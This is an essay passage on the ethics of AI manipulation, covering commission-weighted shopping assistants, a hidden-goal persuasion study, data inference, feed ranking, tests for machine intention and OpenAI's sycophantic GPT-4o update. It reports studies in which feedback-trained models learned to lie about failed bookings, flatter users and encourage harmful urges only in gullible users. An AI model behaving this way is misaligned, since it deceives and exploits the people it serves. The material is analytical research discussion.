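Sunstein accepts that nobody can yet state the full scope of the right. He compares it to the right to privacy, which the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed in 1890 without being entirely clear about what it contained. Their idea later helped produce rules against surveillance and the disclosure of private facts. He considers protection for consumers and investors urgent, but wants lawmakers to be cautious about applying the right to politics. His caution is understandable, since a government that could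 punish manipulative speech might use that power against its critics. But it also means the right would, at least at first, offer little protection against the political chatbots that have changed people's minds in experiments.

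## Ask whose interests are served and whose data is used

A woman whose washing machine has broken asks an AI assistant which new one to buy. The company behind the assistant earns a commission on some machines. The table shows each machine's value to her minus its price, and what the company would earn if she bought it.

| Machine | Value to her | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| The one she would have picked alone | £50 | £0 |
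| Quiet model | £120 | £0 |
| Sponsored model | £80 | £30 |

The assistant recommends the sponsored model, and she buys it. She is £30 better off than if she had chosen alone, so by that comparison the assistant hasn't harmed her. She still has a complaint, because a £30 commission led the assistant to pass over a machine worth £40 more to her.

Her complaint is about exogenous interests. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues explain that the wrong lies in putting someone else's interests ahead of the target's, whether or not the influencer gains anything or the target ends up worse off. If a programmer secretly set the assistant to favour machines made in his home town, she could make the same complaint, even if he earned nothing from it.

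An honest recommendation would have left her £40 better off, but missing out on that money counts as harm only if the company owed her honest advice. The shop down the road didn't tell her about the quiet model either, and nobody would say the shop cost her £40. Using honest advice as the baseline therefore assumes we have already decided whose interests the assistant should serve.

Harm can also occur without any outside interest. An assistant that tries only to get her the best machine might misread the reviews and recommend one that floods her kitchen.

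### Honest selling

Almost all trade serves someone else's goals. A baker wants his customer's money, and she wants his bread more than the money, so both gain. Benn and Lazar (2022), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, point out that online services typically try both to benefit their users and to profit from them. They add that people need help finding things on the internet, and the prospect of profit pays for the tools that provide it. A seller's profit is therefore objectionable only if he gets it by sacrificing interests of the buyer that he ought to protect.

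How far a seller should protect a customer's interests depends on the seller's role. A baker doesn't have to mention the better bakery across the street, because his customers know he is selling his own bread. A mortgage adviser who kept quiet about a cheaper loan would wrong her client, who came to her for a comparison. A mattress shop's chatbot is more like the baker, but a general assistant is more like the adviser when someone asks it to compare every washing machine on the market. If the assistant earns a commission on the machine it recommends, disclosing that would help the shopper decide how far to trust the recommendation, but it wouldn't tell her about a quieter model the assistant left out.

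Charities are a harder case. A fundraiser who persuades a man to give £50 to a children's hospital advances the children's interests at some cost to his own. Few people would object if she asked openly and told the truth. One explanation is that the man cares about sick children, so the goal is partly his. If he didn't care before she spoke to him, we again have to decide whether his old or new values count. The better explanation may be that people sometimes have good reason to put others first, and she only pointed out such a reason.

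### Assistants that earn commission or carry advertising

An engineer could build commission into an assistant's recommendations by giving each product a score:

$$\text{score} = u + wc$$

Here *u* is the product's value to the buyer, *c* is the commission and *w* is the weight given to the company's money compared with the buyer's. The quiet washing machine scores 120 whatever the weight. The sponsored one scores 80 + 30*w*, so it ranks higher only if *w* is more than about 1.33. Above that weight, £1 for the company counts for more than £1.33 for the buyer.

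A weight of 1 would treat the two equally, but even that seems too high for an adviser. If the sponsored machine were worth £100 to her, it would score 130 and be recommended, leaving her £20 worse off. Someone who relies on an adviser expects the commission to have no weight, or at most to decide between equally good products.

Outsiders rarely know how much weight an assistant gives to commissions, and a language model may not have an explicit weight. An evaluator with access to the system could ask it the same thousand shopping questions with and without the information about commissions. If sponsored products come up more often when the model has that information, the commissions are affecting its advice. The evaluator should also compare how products are described, because an assistant can list a product and still put people off it.

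Advertising can be a problem even when the advert beside an answer doesn't change what the answer says. A company that charges for each advert earns more from longer conversations, so it may train its assistant in a way that rewards spreading one useful answer over five replies.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an everyday assistant has a goal that its users don't know about. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK, who each chose a realistic request for advice about a subject such as money, health or relationships. Participants answered a questionnaire about their background, personality and values, and rated their belief in a relevant statement from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. At the end, the researchers told them about any hidden goal.

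There were five kinds of hidden goal, each with a harmful and a "prosocial" version. The harmful commercial goal was to steer people towards spending money and choosing sponsored products, while the prosocial one was to point out cheaper alternatives. The other harmful goals were to encourage people to depend on the assistant emotionally, overwork, reveal unnecessary personal details or adopt a particular worldview. The researchers also varied whether the model could use the person's questionnaire answers, and two control groups talked to a model with no hidden goal.

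The table shows the average change in belief. For the groups with a hidden goal, a positive number means that people moved towards it.

| Hidden goal | Model used the questionnaire | Model did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +10.4 | +9.7 |
| Prosocial | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| None | −0.5 | +3.5 |

The harmful goals moved people by about 10 points, but the prosocial ones had no clear effect. Using the questionnaire did not significantly change either result. The small change in the last group was statistically significant on one test but not another.

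This doesn't show that AI is better at persuading people of harmful things. Shen and colleagues suggest that many participants may have already agreed with the prosocial statements, which left little room for them to agree more strongly. For example, someone who is already sure that it pays to compare prices can't become much surer.

One of the paper's headline figures also looks doubtful. The paper reports that the four groups with a hidden goal moved by an average of 5.8 points, compared with 1.4 for the control groups. But the four groups were similar in size, and their individual averages combine to only about 4.2. The difference between harmful and prosocial goals is much larger and doesn't depend on the 5.8 figure.

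The researchers repeated the study with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people, and beliefs changed by about the same amount. But that comparison counted changes in either direction across all six conditions, so it is weak evidence that harmful goals work equally well with another model.

The main limitation for judging a shopping assistant is that the results combine all five kinds of goal. They don't show how far the commercial goals moved people, or whether anyone would have bought anything. The researchers also avoided high-stakes subjects to protect participants, so the study may understate how much a hidden goal could influence someone choosing a pension or a medical treatment.

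Prosocial goals can also come from outside the person being influenced. Shen and colleagues note that steering someone away from a choice they have carefully considered may be good for society but paternalistic towards them. If a city's travel assistant exaggerates traffic delays so that more people take the train, a driver can object even if she supports train travel.

### What personal data adds

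A man asks an AI assistant to help him write to a solicitor about his divorce. Over the next few weeks he asks it for recipes for one and for films to watch on Saturday night. The assistant infers that he is lonely and recommends a paid dating service on the evenings when his messages sound saddest. He might enjoy the service, and it might be worth the price, but he could still object to the assistant using his sadness to decide when to recommend it.

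Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity helps explain his objection. On her view, people share information under the norms of a particular setting. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and the terms for sharing it. A patient tells his doctor about his drinking so that she can treat him. If she tells his employer, she breaks those norms, even if the employer keeps the secret. The company kept the divorced man's messages to itself but used them on terms he had no reason to expect.

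Expectations are an unreliable standard for new technology. People haven't had AI assistants long enough to agree on what assistants may do with things told to them in confidence. And if every company used those confidences to sell things, people would come to expect it, and the practice would then seem acceptable by that standard. One answer is to judge the practice by the purpose of the setting. People confide in an assistant to get help, and they will confide less if doing so exposes them to sales pitches, so the practice undermines that purpose even if everyone expects it.

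The assistant also inferred something the man never told it. In a similar example from Benn and Lazar, a model trained on many people's data learns that certain music, podcasts and browsing habits tend to go with a particular sexuality. It can then guess the sexuality of a user who has revealed only those habits. Benn and Lazar doubt that such a guess alone wrongs the user. They argue that a user and a service produce the browsing record together, so the user has no right to sole control of it. They also see nothing wrong in drawing a reasonable conclusion from properly obtained information, though acting on that conclusion may be wrong.

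Their view is convincing when a friend guesses from the man's messages that he is lonely, but less so when a company stores the guess. A friend's hunch isn't searchable, but thieves can steal a database of inferred loneliness or sexuality, and a government can demand it. So the company exposes people to risk before it acts on any of its guesses.

Consent doesn't offer much protection against these inferences. Benn and Lazar consider someone who can use a service and share her data freely, use it and share only what she can't avoid sharing, or stay away. They note that a model may need data from only about 20% of a population to make reliable predictions about the rest. If that many people share freely, being careful barely reduces what the model can infer about her. Her only real protection is to stay away, which is hardly reasonable if she needs the internet for work. Benn and Lazar conclude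 that societies should decide together how companies may use such data.

Their objection to mass collection would apply even if companies never misused the data. They imagine someone who could benefit other people by cutting off a little of your hair while you slept. You would never notice, but it would still be wrong without your consent, because it is your body. They think people have a similar claim to some space where nobody can observe them. The claim is strongest against a company that can combine records from phones, doorbells and televisions into a picture of someone's whole life. Selling targeted influence gives companies an ongoing reason to build that picture.

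### Whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive

Companies collect much of this data hoping to influence each person more effectively, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Shen and colleagues cite 2024 research by Matz and others, in which messages tailored to people's psychological traits were more persuasive on consumer, health and political subjects. They also cite Salvi and others, who reported in 2025 that GPT-4 was markedly more persuasive than human opponents in debates when given a little demographic information. This comparison with humans doesn't by itself show how much the information helped, because AI has also beaten champion debaters in typed conversation.

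Comparisons between personalised and generic AI messages have usually found smaller effects. Hackenburg and Margetts had mixed results in 2024, and tailoring added very little in the large 2025 study of persuasion methods. In the hidden-goal study, the questionnaire added 0.7 points to the effect of harmful goals, which could easily be chance. The model does seem to have used the questionnaire, because human raters who read a small sample of the conversations gave the personalised ones 3.8 out of 5 for personalisation, compared with 2.0 for the others.

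These results make a large benefit from simple profiles unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one. Changes in belief varied so much from person to person that the hidden-goal study could easily have missed an effect of two or three points. An assistant could also learn much more from a year of daily conversations than from a questionnaire, including what someone is afraid of and which arguments have worked on them before.

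An assistant may not need a profile to persuade someone. Shen and colleagues had four language models predict each participant's final belief from their first rating and the transcript. The predicted changes correlated moderately with the real ones (about 0.38 to 0.46), and adding demographics and personality scores didn't consistently improve the predictions. People may reveal much of the information an assistant needs as they talk. If so, a rule against buying or storing profiles would protect their privacy but might do little to make them harder to persuade.

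The divorced man has a complaint whether or not he joined the dating service, because the company broke the terms on which he confided in it. If an investigator finds that personalisation had no measurable effect, that answers a complaint about persuasion but leaves his complaint about privacy unresolved.

### Power that nobody checks

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that person never uses it. A tenant whose landlord can evict her on a whim has to stay on good terms with him, however kind he is. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe a similar account, on which being left alone isn't enough for freedom because someone might still hold "reserve control" that they could use whenever they liked.

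Someone could object that almost any stranger could push you into the road, and that doesn't make you unfree whenever you go for a walk. Pettit's view can answer this, because the law checks the stranger's power. The objection that a power nobody will use takes nothing away is harder to dismiss. But the tenant does seem worse off than one with a secure lease, even if neither landlord ever evicts anyone. She can't plan as far ahead, and she may keep quiet about the broken boiler.

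The company behind a popular assistant has a weaker version of the landlord's power. The company could rewrite the assistant's instructions overnight so that the assistant mentioned some political facts more often than others, and users might never notice. But it can't make anyone believe those facts matter, and users who do notice can leave. The power is more worrying when many people rely on the same few assistants and no outsider can see the instructions.

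Benn and Lazar think this kind of objection matters more than the complaints of individual users. They compare personal data to a jigsaw whose pieces belong to millions of people. Each piece is almost worthless, many are duplicates, and assembling them takes a lot of money and skill. They doubt that a company exploits any one user by taking her piece in exchange for a free service, but the finished puzzle gives the company wealth, knowledge and power that the people who supplied the pieces don't share. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, governments could use location and contact data from phones only on Apple's and Google's terms. According to Benn and Lazar, unelected executives at the two companies therefore decided how to balance privacy against public health.

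People who each have only a weak complaint about how an AI influenced them can share a separate, serious complaint about the power behind that influence. Suppose a feed makes each of a million voters 2 percentage points more likely to choose one candidate. No voter has lost much control over her own decision, but the candidate can expect 20,000 extra votes. If the election is close, whoever sets the feed's ranking may have decided it. Even if the better candidate won, the voters can object that one company had this power without their agreement. Benn and Lazar call the underlying problem a crisis of legitimacy. They think people must settle it together, because nobody has an individual right to a particular distribution of power.

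The experiment on X described earlier shows that a ranking algorithm can have such political effects. The table gives Gauthier and colleagues' results for the roughly 1,200 people who were using the chronological feed when the study began.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 20% | 25% |
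| Did not hold a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33% | 41% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The algorithm didn't detectably change which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

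The researchers also compared the posts in the two feeds. Posts by news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and those by political activists 27% more often. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear, and liberal ones about 3%. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average. An algorithm that promoted popular posts to keep people on the site could have produced some of the political slant without anyone wanting it. An earlier study found that the platform already favoured right-wing content when it introduced its algorithm in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company.

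The experiment doesn't show how much X has changed American opinion overall. About three-quarters of participants were already using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the table covers only the minority who weren't. Choosing the chronological feed took some effort, so these people may have reacted differently from most users. The study ended in 2023, and X may have changed its algorithm since.

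A shift in opinion also doesn't show that the feed manipulated anyone. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) argues that a person's behaviour or state of mind is manipulated only if an injustice explains it, whatever the technology was designed to do. An investigator who accepts this view would have to say what was unjust about the ranking, for example that it demoted news organisations while X told users it was neutral. The experiment provides no evidence of such deception.

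The study is better evidence that X's power is hard to check. Gauthier and colleagues worked without the company's cooperation, so they had to pay people to stay on an assigned feed and rely mostly on participants' own reports that they did. To record what people saw, they asked some of them to install a browser extension. They also note that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. Regular access for independent researchers and public notice of major ranking changes would make this power easier to check. Voters could then argue about the ranking before an election instead of learning about its effects years later.

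## Decide whether intention matters and who is responsible

A feed can change people's politics even if nobody at the company wants it to. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes a hypothetical Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and adverts that will interest people. The algorithm measures interest by how long they watch and how often they click. After some training, it shows Americans of all political views extreme right-wing videos calling for insurrection, next to adverts for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others find them repulsive, but both groups keep watching and clicking.

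The engineer expected the algorithm to find things people already wanted to see, so he doesn't seem to have been trying to manipulate anyone. But a viewer who bought a gun out of fear still seems to have a complaint. An investigator has to decide whether that complaint depends on someone intending the effect, and who is responsible if nobody did.

### People who manipulate without a plan

Even people can manipulate others without planning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator only has to aim at getting someone to do something and be reckless about how, and doesn't have to be aware of this. A salesman who says whatever comes into his head to close a deal could be manipulating the customer, even if he never decided to mislead anyone.

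The philosopher Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention could reply that Joan is just generous, but that would be hard to believe if the presents stopped as soon as the relatives began to visit.

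Young children can also seem manipulative before they are capable of complicated intentions. We may blame them less than an adult, but it would be strange to conclude that they can't manipulate anyone. Whether an act is manipulative is therefore a different question from how much to blame whoever did it. This distinction lets us ask whether software is manipulative, even though few people want to blame an algorithm.

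But the examples don't settle the matter for machines. Joan wants her relatives' attention, even if she doesn't admit it to herself, while the Instagram algorithm may not want anything.

### Whether a machine can manipulate

Jessica Pepp and three other philosophers, who also wrote the Instagram example, compare several answers in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. One is that manipulation requires no intention, only a certain kind of influence, such as one that makes people's beliefs, desires or emotions worse. This covers the algorithm, but it also covers accidents that manipulate no one. In one of the chapter's cases, a superstitious woman mistakes a streak of mud for a crack in the pavement and becomes anxious about stepping on it. In another, a man who has left a relationship built on heavy drinking suddenly wants alcohol when he sees a stranger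 who looks like his ex-partner.

Pepp and her co-authors therefore add the condition that a behaviour is manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in this way helps explain why it occurs. The mud fails this condition, because the fact that cracks frighten people doesn't explain why the mud looks like one. But the algorithm shows the propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching for longer than they would rationally choose to, so its behaviour meets the condition. Joan's presents do too, since their tendency to make people feel guilty helps explain why she gives them.

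The opposite answer is that nothing without intentions can manipulate. In another chapter, the philosopher Sven Nyholm compares this view to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. The view works well when a political campaign uses an algorithm to trick voters, because the campaign is the manipulator. In the Instagram case, it implies that nobody manipulated the viewers, even though they saw what a propagandist might have chosen. Someone who accepts that conclusion can still object to the harm.

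Two other answers fall in between. Pepp and her co-authors consider whether talk of manipulative machines is loose, as when people say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary without thinking that the scene has a mind. Such talk could still be useful if it led people to scrutinise developers. Nyholm thinks a machine can act in a "manipulation-like" way. For example, a sex robot that appears to love its user might deceive him and play on his needs, though it lacks the kind of agency for which we hold people responsible. Nyholm also thinks machines can belong to human–machine teams that manipulate, because people design, monitor and update the machines and decide whether to keep using them.

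Pepp and her co-authors lean towards choosing whichever concept of manipulation best serves its purpose. If part of that purpose is to help regulators, they think the concept should leave out intentions, because judgements about people's inner states are unreliable. Courts make such judgements every day, but they have little precedent for judging an algorithm's intentions. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the US, but not in the UK.

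The last answer is that an algorithm is manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. But if a careful team and a careless team released identical algorithms, on this view only the careless team's would be manipulative, even though both would show people the same videos. A lack of care seems to explain why we blame the designer better than it explains why the videos are manipulative. For the second question, the condition Pepp and her co-authors propose is more useful, because an investigator can look for evidence of why a behaviour survived training.

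### Finding an incentive with a causal diagram

Part of that evidence is whether the behaviour had a training incentive. Carroll and colleagues describe a tool for finding such incentives, the causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show how a system's decisions affect the world and its own reward. The important path for a news feed looks like this:

$$a_1 \rightarrow s_2 \rightarrow r_2$$

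Here *a*₁ is the post the feed shows today, *s*₂ is the user's state tomorrow, including their mood and opinions, and *r*₂ is tomorrow's reward, such as the minutes they spend reading. The full diagram has other arrows, such as one from today's post to today's reward. A system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. If an outrageous post today makes someone angrier tomorrow, and angry people read longer, the feed has an incentive to make people angry.

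The incentive depends on which rewards count. The news app described earlier would choose outrage only if rewards more than one day ahead counted. But training a system only on immediate rewards doesn't remove every incentive, because a single chatbot reply can change what someone believes just before they rate it.

Engineers can also bring back the long-term incentive without noticing. Suppose they train each version of a feed only to maximise that day's clicks, but every month they keep whichever version made the most money. Over a year, they may select a feed that makes people use it compulsively.

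A system can behave manipulatively without this kind of incentive, as when a language model imitates a manipulative character from a novel it was trained on. A system may also have an incentive and never act on it, so an investigator needs evidence of what the system does as well as a diagram.

The diagram is useful to a developer even before there is any such evidence, because it shows which path to cut. The developer could penalise the system for influencing the user's state, or train it as if its outputs had no effect on that state. However, it is often unclear what to draw. For instance, the diagram must show a person's beliefs and preferences separately, but the two aren't so distinct in real people. As of 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied these diagrams to language models.

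### Tests for intention in software

Some researchers define intention by how a system makes choices, so they can look for it without deciding whether the system has a mind. One rough test comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018). An agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. The test assumes that the agent chooses the action it expects to turn out best by its own standards. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a user how lonely it will be when he leaves. By this test, if it wouldn't have said so had this not affected how long he stayed, it intended to keep him there.

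Carroll and colleagues also summarise a definition by Henry Ashton, one of their co-authors, which he based on criminal law. An AI system intends a result through an action if:

- it had other actions available;
- it can observe when the result occurs;
- it foresees that the action will cause the result; and
- the result benefits the system.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose engineers score a homework assistant on accuracy and session length. A pupil asks for a full proof, and the assistant writes three pages. It could have written less, it foresaw that the proof would lengthen the session, it can see that this happened, and its score goes up. By Ashton's conditions, it intended the longer session. But if it would have written the same proof even with no effect on the session, it didn't intend that effect by Halpern's test. Halpern's result seems better here, because the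 pupil got what she asked for.

Both tests require knowing what a system predicts and what it is trying to achieve, and nobody can directly observe either in a language model. The score used in training is an unreliable guide to the system's goal. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which systems learned their training tasks perfectly but pursued a different goal in unfamiliar surroundings.

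A model's behaviour may also continue after the reward for it ends. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings and it learns to flatter them. A shop then puts it on a website with no rating button, where it keeps flattering people. By Halpern's test, it isn't flattering them to get good ratings, since it does so even when there are no ratings. But the flattery may still be manipulative on the view of Pepp and her co-authors, because its effect on earlier users explains why the chatbot does it. An investigator can therefore have good evidence of how training produced a behaviour without any evidence of intention.

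Carroll and colleagues think intention is still worth looking for, because it distinguishes a consistent pattern from an accident, such as a manipulative message that a system tries once at random. They stress that calling a system's behaviour intentional in this sense doesn't absolve its designers.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, none of which the company had intended.

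OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests before release, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none of them specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its tests before release measured it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company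 could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback, which seems right. This is the company's account, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. But if the account is accurate, the company was at least careless, because it knew about the risk and had no test for it.

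OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. These changes are sensible, but a third promise is less reassuring. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much weight on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. This might discourage empty compliments, but the causal diagram suggests a new danger, because a model rewarded over months has more opportunities to gain by changing what satisfies people.

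### Training models on simulated users

OpenAI couldn't isolate the effect of the ratings because it had changed several things at once, but experiments can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to simulated users. They used the conversations with especially good or bad feedback to train it, and repeated the process several times. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. The table shows the results in four settings.

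| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Supporting the urge | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning the error | Claim it had booked the ticket, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
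| A user asks a political question | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds, and larger models from another family also became more harmful, although nobody had told any of them to manipulate or lie.

In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. So for the conversations about harmful urges, the researchers made most users independent-minded and only a few gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

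The usual safeguards did not work well. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, even at 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the conversations about urges, though it did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting, where the model stopped lying about tickets and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

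The selective behaviour looks a lot like intention on Halpern's test, because the model didn't offer encouragement when doing so wouldn't earn good feedback. But the model may only have learned to encourage anyone who sounds gullible, without predicting how they would respond. An evaluator could check this by telling the model that a particular gullible user hates being encouraged. If the model stopped encouraging that user, that would be some evidence that it was acting on a prediction.

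Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and only rarely stated a plainly harmful motive. This is weak evidence of intention either way, because earlier research has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers admit that the setting about trying something harmful is unrealistic, because the simulated users who went ahead had a good experience. The results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens in products. Real ratings do give some reason for concern, since Claude's users gave a thumbs up at a higher than average rate to conversations that risked disempowering them. Williams and colleagues also cite a study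 by Wen and others with real evaluators, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

### Dividing the responsibility

Halpern offers a way to think about how much blame someone deserves for a bad outcome, compared with something else they could have done:

$$\text{blame} = \delta \times \frac{N - \max(c' - c,\ 0)}{N}$$

Here *δ* is how much more likely the outcome was with the person's action than with the alternative, according to their beliefs before acting. The cost of the action is *c*, and the cost of the alternative is *c′*. The larger *N* is, the less cost can excuse the person.

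Suppose a company thinks a new model has a 30% chance of flattering people harmfully if released today, but only a 5% chance after two more weeks of testing, so *δ* is 0.25. If waiting costs 2 units more than releasing today and *N* is 10, the company's blame is 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. If *N* is 4, it falls to 0.125. The mathematics doesn't determine *N*, so the formula can't settle how much a company should spend on safety. Under the formula, though, the company is to blame only for risks it could have reduced.

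A company might try to escape blame by never investigating the risk, then sincerely estimating it at 1%. Halpern prevents this by assuming that the agent's beliefs are reasonable. A developer that trains a model on thumbs-up ratings in 2026 can't reasonably claim it never considered that the model might learn to flatter users.

Developers carry most of the responsibility for what training produces, because they choose the rewards and decide when to release the model. They are also the only ones who can run some of the necessary checks. In the experiments on simulated users, public tests largely missed the harmful behaviour, and Williams and colleagues think developers may need to inspect replies to the kinds of conversation used in training. Outsiders seldom have access to those conversations. Pepp and her co-authors conclude that companies should take suitable precautions before releasing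 algorithms that might manipulate people, whatever their engineers intended.

A deployer is a business that uses someone else's model to serve customers. A gym that uses a chatbot to handle cancellations can't inspect how the developer trained it, so the gym is hardly to blame if the chatbot has a hidden tendency to target gullible people. But the gym writes the chatbot's instructions and can read its conversations. If the gym tells the chatbot to keep as many members as possible and never checks how it does this, the gym is responsible for guilt trips it could easily have found.

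Users are responsible for what they deliberately do with a system. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a message that will frighten his sister into lending him money is the manipulator, even if the chatbot writes every word. People who reward harmful replies to corrupt a model also share the blame for what it learns. Someone who gives a thumbs up to a kind reply after a bad day doesn't share that blame, because her rating makes almost no difference and she can't foresee how a company will use it.

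### What double effect adds

Companies often say they didn't intend a harm. Under the doctrine of double effect, that might matter because causing a harm can be permissible when it is a foreseen side effect of doing something good, even if causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. The good must also be important enough to justify the harm.

The usual illustration is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever and sends it down a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people think it reasonable to pull the lever. In a second version, the side track loops back to the main one, and only hitting the man stops the trolley from reaching the five. People tend to judge pulling the lever less permissible in this version. By Halpern's rough test, the person at the lever intends the trolley to hit the man only in the second version, because they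 would have no reason to pull the lever if the trolley were going to miss him, whereas in the first version they would pull it anyway.

Two companies might give their health chatbots the same warm voice. One wants patients to describe their symptoms more fully, though it expects a few of them to become too attached. The other wants patients to become attached because attached patients renew their subscriptions. If nobody became attached, the first company would keep the voice and the second would have no reason to. Under the doctrine of double effect, the second company is therefore more blameworthy, even if equal numbers of patients become attached. The first company still has to show that the benefit is worth the harm and that it couldn't get the same benefit more safely.

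A company's good intentions don't make a patient who becomes too attached any better off, as critics of the doctrine can point out. But the company's aim still matters to a regulator, because it helps predict what the company will do next. The first company should welcome a voice that works just as well and causes less attachment, while the second would lose money by adopting it.

Automated training makes the doctrine harder to apply, because a company can choose a goal without choosing the means. Suppose a third company trains its chatbot only to increase renewals, and the chatbot learns to make patients attached to it. At first the company neither intends nor foresees this, so its fault is at most a lack of care. If its staff then discover that the attachment is increasing renewals and keep the chatbot for that reason, the attachment has become the company's means of making money. Refusing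 to read the conversations to avoid finding out would be a poor excuse.

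## Weigh the reasons and reach a verdict

An investigator may find that a chatbot hid something from its users, cost them money and enriched its owner. Before she can reach a verdict, she has to decide how much each of these objections counts and whether they are separate.

### How much an objection counts

An absolute objection holds whatever the consequences. Kant notoriously held that lying is wrong in this way. Few philosophers think the same about manipulation, because that would forbid an interrogator from manipulating a terrorist even to find out where she planted a bomb.

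A pro tanto objection always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view the interrogator may go ahead, but if an honest method would find the bomb just as quickly, he should use it. A presumption, which philosophers often call "prima facie" wrongness, is different because the context can cancel it altogether. A poker player who bluffs has no reason to look for an honest way to win the hand, and a playwright needs no excuse for working on the audience's fears.

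Marcia Baron combines these two views. She presumes that manipulation is wrong but accepts that some contexts cancel the presumption. Where they don't, she treats the wrong as pro tanto, so a great enough good can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this may be the most plausible position, and it fits the cases well.

Developers can leave a design alone if the context cancels an objection to it. If a benefit outweighs the objection instead, they should keep looking for a design that provides the benefit without the fault.

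They may also owe people something afterwards. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a draft reply to another philosopher, compares someone who breaks a promise to save many lives with police who lock up a hostage taker. The promise stayed in force, so the person relying on it may deserve an apology. The hostage taker deserves none because he forfeited his right to walk free, though that doesn't show that locking people up is normally harmless.

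### Whether manipulation is usually bad

Shlomo Cohen rejects even the presumption against manipulation. He argues that it isn't pro tanto wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. He also thinks it isn't bad in itself, because it is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other when arguing would fail or make things worse. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), Cohen denies that manipulation must be disrespectful just because it involves power over someone.

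His first argument doesn't challenge the presumption, which requires only that manipulation is usually wrong. The second does, but it depends on his broad definition, which counts many kind acts as manipulation. As the encyclopedia points out, anyone who adopts such a definition still has to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong.

For an investigator, the dispute mainly affects who has to justify their position. If there is a presumption against manipulation, a company that manipulates its users must show why this is acceptable, whereas if Cohen is right, its critics must first identify something wrong with what it did. An investigator who follows Barnhill's advice will identify that wrong in either case. Cohen's best examples are a poor defence of a sales assistant, because they involve people smoothing a relationship they both want.

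### Gibert's view

The philosopher Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation. On her Reductive View, it is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference, and the wrong consists entirely in that infringement. She rejects the common explanation that manipulation is wrong because it impairs or bypasses people's practical reasoning. In her introduction, reproduced in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she traces that explanation to what she considers a mistaken idea, that manipulation is wrong because it prevents people from acting autonomously.

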